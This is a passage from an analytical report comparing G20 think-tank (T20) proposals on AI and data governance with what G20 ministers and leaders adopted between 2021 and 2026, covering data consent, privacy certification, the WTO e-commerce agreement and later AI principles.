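Official data would give users their bargaining power. A map app, for example, needs a name and an email address to open an account, and under the scheme it could take these only from the user's authenticated record. The user could grant access to that record only if the app accepted terms for location data, such as not passing it to advertisers. One user has little leverage over a large platform, so Snower and Twomey expect most people to bargain through an agent, much as workers do through a union. Users would have less leverage over a site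 that tracks visitors without asking them to register. If more services came to depend on official records, using the internet anonymously would also become harder.

The categories are also less clear than the table suggests. The 2021 brief lists location data from phones as coming from the person, but *Implementing an Individual-Empowered Data Governance Regime* (Twomey and Snower), a follow-up for the next year's T20, lists the same data as coming from others. Under the 2021 classification, a company would need the user's permission to obtain a record of the user's movements, while under the later one it could hold the record but would have to use it in the user's interests.

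### Payment, privacy and the communiqué

Both briefs reject tick-box consent and propose that intermediaries manage data for people who cannot negotiate alone. Aaronson and colleagues cite Snower and Twomey's user-centred approach as a way to build trust within a country. The briefs also share a difficulty, because both would let people earn money from their data while treating privacy as worth protecting in itself.

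Snower and Twomey expect individual control to create markets in which prices reward people for supplying data, and they say it would also protect fundamental rights. But a right normally protects people whatever their income, while a market gives poorer people more reason to sell their data. A sale can also expose others, since one person's contacts or genetic data reveal something about friends and relatives who never agreed to the sale.

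The sums would probably be small. The 2022 follow-up values the market between data aggregators and those seeking to influence users at more than $465 billion a year. Divided among roughly five billion internet users, that is about $93 each, before subtracting the cost of running the services. Advertisers pay more to reach wealthy people, so the poor would probably get less than the average. A law could reduce the conflict by setting minimum protections that nobody can sell, such as the duty to use profiles in a person's interests. Snower and Twomey do not say whether people could waive that duty for money.

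The communiqué included the option of requiring firms to compensate people who let them use their data in surveys and other activities. It also adopted Snower and Twomey's call for oversight of data traders, modelled on accounting standards, but with a different aim. Snower and Twomey wanted to ensure that companies do not use personal data "to manipulate" people. The communiqué's aim is to ensure that the data "are not manipulated", which would protect the accuracy of the records rather than the people they describe.

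The communiqué's trade section starts from the needs of commerce and calls for governments to remove data-localisation rules, which require companies to store or process data within a country, while keeping "regulatory flexibility" on data protection. It also recommends different treatment for different types of data, privacy regimes that work together, and technical help for developing countries. Aaronson and colleagues would support most of this, but their diagnosis implies that governments will be tempted to bring localisation rules back if they don't deal with the distrust behind them. Snower and Twomey's controls are tied to the person rather than the territory, so in principle they could make localisation less necessary, although they write little about borders in their brief.

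With enough flexibility, a government could repeal a localisation rule and then set conditions for transfers so strict that companies keep the data in the country anyway. According to the European Commission's *Digital Trade Agreements* (2025), the EU's approach is to ban a closed list of localisation requirements, make no general commitment to the free flow of data, and keep a specific exception for privacy.

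### What happened to the certificates

The APEC half of the proposal largely came about. In April 2022 governments in the APEC system agreed to set up a separate Global CBPR Forum, and its certifications started on 2 June 2025, according to Japan's trade ministry, METI (2025). Any jurisdiction may now apply if its laws fit the Forum's framework and its privacy regulator joins the Forum's enforcement network. The Global CBPR Forum's *Members & Associates* lists nine members from the old APEC system and a tenth, the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own data protection law. Bermuda, Mauritius, Nigeria and the United Kingdom are associates.

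The system is still small. About 100 companies held certificates at the launch, and the number grew by 30% in nine months, according to the Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026). Japan, Singapore, the Dubai centre and Bermuda recognise the certificate as a legal mechanism for transfers. From April 2027 the number of requirements will rise from 50 to 57, with new rules on children's and sensitive data, risk assessment and breach notification. These changes bring the system closer to European law, but the EU is not a member, and a certificate does not replace an adequacy decision.

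The new Forum closely resembles what Aaronson and colleagues recommended less than a year earlier, but this is weak evidence that their brief influenced the governments that founded it. Those governments already ran the APEC system and had their own commercial reasons to extend it.

### A WTO agreement without data flows

The text that the WTO talks produced in July 2024 does not guarantee that data can cross borders. Negotiators dropped the proposed rules on data flows, localisation and source code after the United States withdrew its support for its own proposals in 2023, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). The copy published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does contain an exception for personal data protection. In a March 2024 draft, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *WTO: Agreement on Electronic Commerce*, this exception allowed governments to restrict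 transfers if their law provided some generally applicable way to make them. The EU's system of adequacy decisions and contract clauses would meet that condition.

The agreement is not yet in force. Adding it to the WTO's rules requires the consent of all members, which the participants have failed to get. On 28 March 2026, 66 of them adopted interim arrangements to apply it among themselves, as they announced in *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2026). By July there were 67. India and Pakistan question the use of WTO institutions for the deal, and the United States, which has not joined, insists that it is not a WTO agreement, according to *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal*, a 2026 post on the Trade β Blog. The participants hope to bring it into force by mid-2027,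 according to *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (Omnitrans, 2026). Ratification is under way. Switzerland, for example, is consulting on the agreement until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, *WTO*, 2026).

The parties to the e-commerce agreement must review it within two years of its entry into force and may then negotiate on the issues they left out, including data flows, according to WITA's *WTO Members Seal Plurilateral E-Commerce Deal*. The communiqué's trade recommendations also asked the G20 to uphold the WTO's ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, in place since 1998. The ban expired on 30 March 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026), though the participants in the e-commerce agreement have committed not to charge one another such duties.

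### From digital barter to data agency

The G20 never created a Data Governance Board, but think tanks have kept asking for something like it. During Brazil's presidency in 2024, T20 and three other engagement groups called for a "D20" to work out a common position on data governance. Mishra, Nicole and colleagues (2025) mention this call in *Catalysing Positive Digital Infrastructure Innovation*, a brief for T20 South Africa that also discusses personal control. They define "data agency" as people's ability to control how others use, share and monetise their data. They find consent inadequate, as the two 2021 briefs did, and criticise the GDPR for leaving the power of large platforms intact.

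Their remedy relies more on technology. They want governments to require open-source, decentralised protocols, so that people can move their data between services and decide who sees it. One of their examples is Solid, which the government of Flanders uses. With Solid, each person keeps their data in a personal online store and grants or refuses access to it. Such protocols would provide some of the tools that Snower and Twomey's scheme needs, but they cannot by themselves stop a company from refusing service to people who don't share their data.

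The continuity has an institutional explanation, since two of the seven authors work at the Global Solutions Initiative, which Snower founded. Two others work at the Project Liberty Institute, and the wider Project Liberty organisation backs one of the protocols the brief presents as a model. The Project Liberty Institute (2025) says the brief "feeds directly into" T20 South Africa's communiqué. That would show influence within T20, which is much easier to achieve than influence on the G20's governments.

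## What the G20 ministers and leaders adopted, and how far it matched the proposals

The digital ministers who met in Trieste endorsed trustworthy AI, comparable indicators and interoperable data rules, which the think tanks also wanted. They did not create a stability board, an AI ethics committee or a new system of data certificates. The think tanks changed their requests between July and October 2021, so how closely the outcome appears to match the proposals depends partly on which T20 text is used for comparison.

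### How T20's requests changed

T20 Italy's July text, *Preliminary findings and proposals by Task Force 4 on Digital Transformation*, called for a Digital Stability Board to coordinate standards and monitor their implementation. The task force also wanted each State to adopt an "ethics-by-design" method, in which developers build ethical requirements into an AI system from the start. It asked governments to redesign "notice and consent" for personal data, make officially authenticated records the only legal source of details such as names and birth dates, and ban the monetisation of children's data.

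Within a month, T20 and B20 issued a weaker joint statement to the ministers. They asked the G20 only to promote "multi-stakeholder entities" that "may coordinate and shape" standards and policies. They no longer named the board, and they dropped the monitoring, ethics by design, official data and the ban on monetising children's data. On consent, they proposed more transparency for consumers about their own data, although they still called in their conclusion for "meaningful control".

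The need to agree with business probably explains much of this. The co-chairs of B20's digital task force included executives from Microsoft, Ericsson and Walmart. B20 Italy's policy paper, *Digital Transformation* (2021), asked the G20 to build on existing international working groups and warned against over-regulating AI, which left little room for a new board with a monitoring role. At least one sentence of the joint statement, urging the G20 to avoid "data protectionism" without undermining states' autonomy on privacy, came almost word for word from the B20 paper.

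In the October communiqué, T20 Italy restored the board's name and monitoring role. It kept the Foundational and Operational Frameworks for trustworthy AI and asked for a G20 ethics committee with representatives of the national ethics committees. But it dropped the G20-AI agency, so the G20's members would have had to agree on the metrics themselves. It also left out the Data Governance Board and did not restore the rule on official data or the ban on monetising children's data to the digital recommendations.

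In July the task force asked regulators in APEC and the EU to make their privacy rules interoperable. In August the joint statement by T20 and B20 asked more specifically that the APEC and EU certification schemes both admit outside countries. T20 Italy's October communiqué took up that request in nearly the same words.

### What the ministers adopted in Trieste

In the G20's Trieste Declaration (2021), the ministers reaffirmed their "willingness to implement trustworthy Artificial Intelligence", guided by the 2019 principles. Most of what they added concerned small firms. They observed that few companies used AI and that small firms lagged well behind large ones, especially in developing countries. They promised to consider the needs of small firms and start-ups when designing policy, and they favoured regulatory sandboxes where firms could experiment with AI.

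Annex 1 to the declaration lists examples of policies governments could adopt, such as training managers to understand what AI can and cannot do, building public infrastructure for health data or AI training data, letting start-ups use intellectual property as collateral for loans, and buying AI from a wider range of suppliers. The annex has no targets or deadlines, and governments can use as much or as little of it as they like.

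The ministers also wanted better measurement of AI, "notably its diffusion and impact across the economy", with indicators that are comparable between countries. Casalone and colleagues also wanted comparable indicators, but theirs would measure whether AI in public services is fair, transparent and under human control. A country in which every hospital used AI would score well on diffusion even if no doctor could explain the results. The ministers came closer to the brief in their passage on digital government, where they promised to manage risks including "bias in algorithms", but they did not propose a way to check whether governments had done so.

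On data flows, the G20 acknowledged an OECD report that compared national rules for cross-border transfers and found common features. It wrote that such commonalities "can foster future interoperability", but this statement committed no member to any action. The declaration does not mention APEC's privacy certificates, the EU's adequacy decisions or the e-commerce talks at the WTO.

The main institutional change was to turn the Digital Economy Task Force into the Digital Economy Working Group. Under its terms of reference in Annex 3, the group shares information and views, seeks "an understanding on policies", works by consensus and meets at least twice a year. It reports annually to leaders, ministers and sherpas. It has no mandate to coordinate standards or review what governments do. It therefore resembles the Financial Stability Forum, the FSB's weaker predecessor, more than the board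 Fay and Medhora proposed. Its members are government delegates. The terms of reference allow the presidency to invite engagement groups to give their views, "notably the B20 task force on digitalization", but do not mention T20.

### The proposals and the ministers' text compared

In the table, "adopted" would mean that the ministers accepted the substance of a request. "Partly echoed" means that they endorsed a related aim or a weaker measure. The verdicts describe only how closely the outcome resembles the request.

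| T20 request | Closest text in the Trieste Declaration | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Stability Board to coordinate standards and monitor their use | A working group of officials who exchange information and views | Absent |
| Common frameworks for trustworthy AI in each State | The 2019 principles reaffirmed, with examples of national policies | Partly echoed |
| G20 committee on AI ethics | A general aim of "preventing ethical risks" | Absent |
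| Common indicators of trustworthy AI | A call for more comparable indicators of AI's diffusion and impact | Partly echoed |
| APEC and EU certification schemes open to other countries | OECD work on commonalities that "can foster future interoperability" | Partly echoed |
| "Soft law" on privacy in the WTO e-commerce talks | None | Absent |
| A replacement for "notice and consent" | Consumer education, and digital identity that relies on users' consent | Absent |
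| Official authentication as the only legal source of official data | Support for trusted, portable digital identity | Partly echoed |
| A ban on monetising children's data | Non-binding principles on children's safety and privacy | Partly echoed |

The G20 did not fully adopt any of the proposals, and some of the partial matches are weak. On digital identity, the ministers supported systems based on the user's "freely given, specific, and informed consent". Snower and Twomey wanted user control to give people bargaining power over companies, whereas the ministers were mostly concerned with access to public services. The ministers also said that governments should keep other ways of obtaining services, which is a useful safeguard because a person who cannot get a benefit without a digital identity has not really consented to using one.

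Children's rights online became a G20 digital priority for the first time in 2021. In Annex 2, the ministers asked for safety and privacy by design and for ways to make families aware of harmful commercial practices. The think tanks had wanted to prohibit companies from earning money from children's data, but a company could meet all of the ministers' requests and still do so.

### Whether the think tanks influenced the ministers

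Some evidence suggests that T20 influenced the ministers. They thanked T20 by name, and G20's *The Digital Ministers Approve a Declaration Identifying 12 Actions* (2021) confirms that officials consulted the engagement groups during the year. Ascani, who had helped open T20's digital forum in June, attended the Trieste meeting. The wording is also close in one place, where T20 and B20 hoped that the certification schemes would move "towards interoperability in the future" and the ministers wrote of "future interoperability".

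The ministers' thanks are weak evidence of influence, since the same paragraph thanks six engagement groups and ten international organisations. The similar wording is more suggestive, but the joint statement may have appeared only the day before the ministers met. T20 could have sent it to officials earlier. The July recommendations, which also asked for interoperability, came out about three weeks before the Trieste meeting, and the full briefs came out after it. The July recommendations did not include the G20-level ethics committee, so officials could have known of that proposal only through private contact with its authors.

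Most of the shared language is also older than the proposals. In their declaration, the ministers noted that their predecessors had wanted in 2020 to identify "commonalities between existing approaches" to data flows. On AI, Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov (2022), in *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report*, trace "human-centered" and "trustworthy" through earlier G20 texts. The policy recommendations that accompanied the 2019 principles, which they also summarise, already included controlled environments for testing AI and "internationally comparable metrics". The ministers therefore had a source within the G20 for both sandboxes and comparable indicators. The 2020 ministers' text, as reposted in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*, had a section on trustworthy AI that covered possible effects on security, ethics and human rights.

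According to the ministers, discussion of the new working group began in 2020 under the Saudi presidency, before T20 Italy had started work.

The OECD's influence is much easier to trace than T20's. The ministers quoted its report on data transfers, with a footnote, and took the principles on children from an OECD recommendation. The OECD also helped compile the G20's collections of practices on digital identity and online public services. None of Task Force 4's distinctive terms, such as "Digital Stability Board", "ethics by design" and "notice and consent", appears in the Trieste Declaration. The B20 sentence on data protectionism is an example of one group taking another's text, and the declaration contains nothing comparable from T20. The think tanks may have encouraged officials to keep trust and interoperability on the agenda, but no particular provision can be traced to them.

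The ministers' focus on small firms is closer to B20's paper than to Task Force 4's July recommendations, which do not mention small firms. B20 Italy wanted governments and industry to explain the benefits of AI to businesses, "especially MSMEs" (micro, small and medium-sized enterprises), and reported that 43% of smaller European firms were unsure what they would gain from new technology. It proposed easier loans, vouchers, advice from innovation hubs and platforms for sharing examples. It also asked for interoperable digital identities and recommended the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, which the ministers mention in Annex 1.

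Even so, B20 may not have been the source. Its paper cites a web page accessed in June 2021, so the finished version can't have reached officials much before T20's recommendations did. The Italian presidency had itself put small firms at the centre of the ministers' discussions. B20 and the ministers may have been responding to the same priority, or B20 may have pressed its case in meetings earlier in the year. Dated drafts showing that officials added B20 or T20 wording to the declaration after a consultation would be far better evidence of influence than the similarity of the final texts.

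### The leaders' commitment in Rome

The leaders made 225 commitments in Rome, 26 of them on the digital economy, according to *The 2021 G20 Rome Summit Commitments* (Warren, 2021). Only health had more, with 35. On AI, the leaders promised to "advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles" while considering the needs of small firms and start-ups.

The leaders shortened what the ministers had agreed in August. The ministers wanted to encourage "competition, innovation, diversity and inclusion", but the leaders kept only competition and innovation. They added nothing recognisable from T20's October communiqué. On data flows they again followed the ministers and promised more work on what national rules have in common, according to Aduana News' *La declaracion final de los lideres del G20 aborda multiples desafios globales*.

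In the Rome Leaders' Declaration (2021), the G20 leaders established a Joint Finance-Health Task Force to improve cooperation on pandemics and told it to report back by early 2022. So although they didn't create a digital board, they weren't opposed to creating new bodies in general that year. The pandemic had given every member an urgent reason to cooperate on health, but the members still disagreed about who should control data and platforms.

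Researchers in Toronto and Moscow later assessed whether governments had kept the AI promise. Dawe and colleagues scored each member's actions between 1 November 2021 and 14 October 2022, giving +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial and −1 for none. Ten members complied fully, nine partially, and South Africa not at all. The average score is (10 − 1) / 20 = +0.45, or 73% on a scale where −1 is 0% and +1 is 100%.

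To get full marks, a government had to take strong action in five areas: AI research, digital infrastructure and data sharing, the policy environment, skills, and international cooperation. Some of that action also had to target small firms or start-ups. Funding, new laws and new institutions counted as strong action, but declarations of intent did not.

A high score does not show that the Rome summit changed what a government did. Argentina's full mark, for example, is based partly on a pledge of 950 million pesos for 68 regional technology hubs, made on 18 November 2021. The summit had ended less than three weeks earlier, so the government had probably planned the spending beforehand. The five areas also come from the part of the 2019 principles that deals with national policy, so a government could score +1 without showing that any AI system had become fairer or easier to explain.

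The scores are not evidence of T20's influence either, because they measure what governments did after the leaders agreed on a text, not how the text came about. A member could comply fully with a promise that think tanks had no part in, or ignore one that they had written.

### G20 texts on AI since 2021

In 2025, under South Africa's presidency, a G20 task force on AI was still referring to the 2019 principles, along with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the UN's Global Digital Compact. The task force stressed "global AI governance" in which developing countries could take a meaningful part. This was closer to Fay and Medhora's concern for countries outside the three digital powers than anything the ministers wrote in Trieste.

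The emphasis changed in 2026, when the United States held the G20 presidency. Before a ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official said that Washington would ask members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

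On 2 September the ministers agreed on a statement with six themes, among them "pro-innovation policy frameworks", workforce training, intellectual property and technical standards for AI, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). They also adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which opens by calling for policies that "intentionally promote innovation" and encourage private investment. MeriTalk reports that the principles advise governments to apply existing sector rules where appropriate, and to write new ones only for problems those rules cannot address.

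The American position is incompatible with a Digital Stability Board, even though the G20's agenda includes technical standards, the board's intended first subject. The Carolina Principles fit better with Casalone and colleagues' advice to regulate the uses of AI, since rules for medicine or banking do roughly that, but the resemblance does not show that the brief influenced them. The leaders are due to take their own position at the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026).
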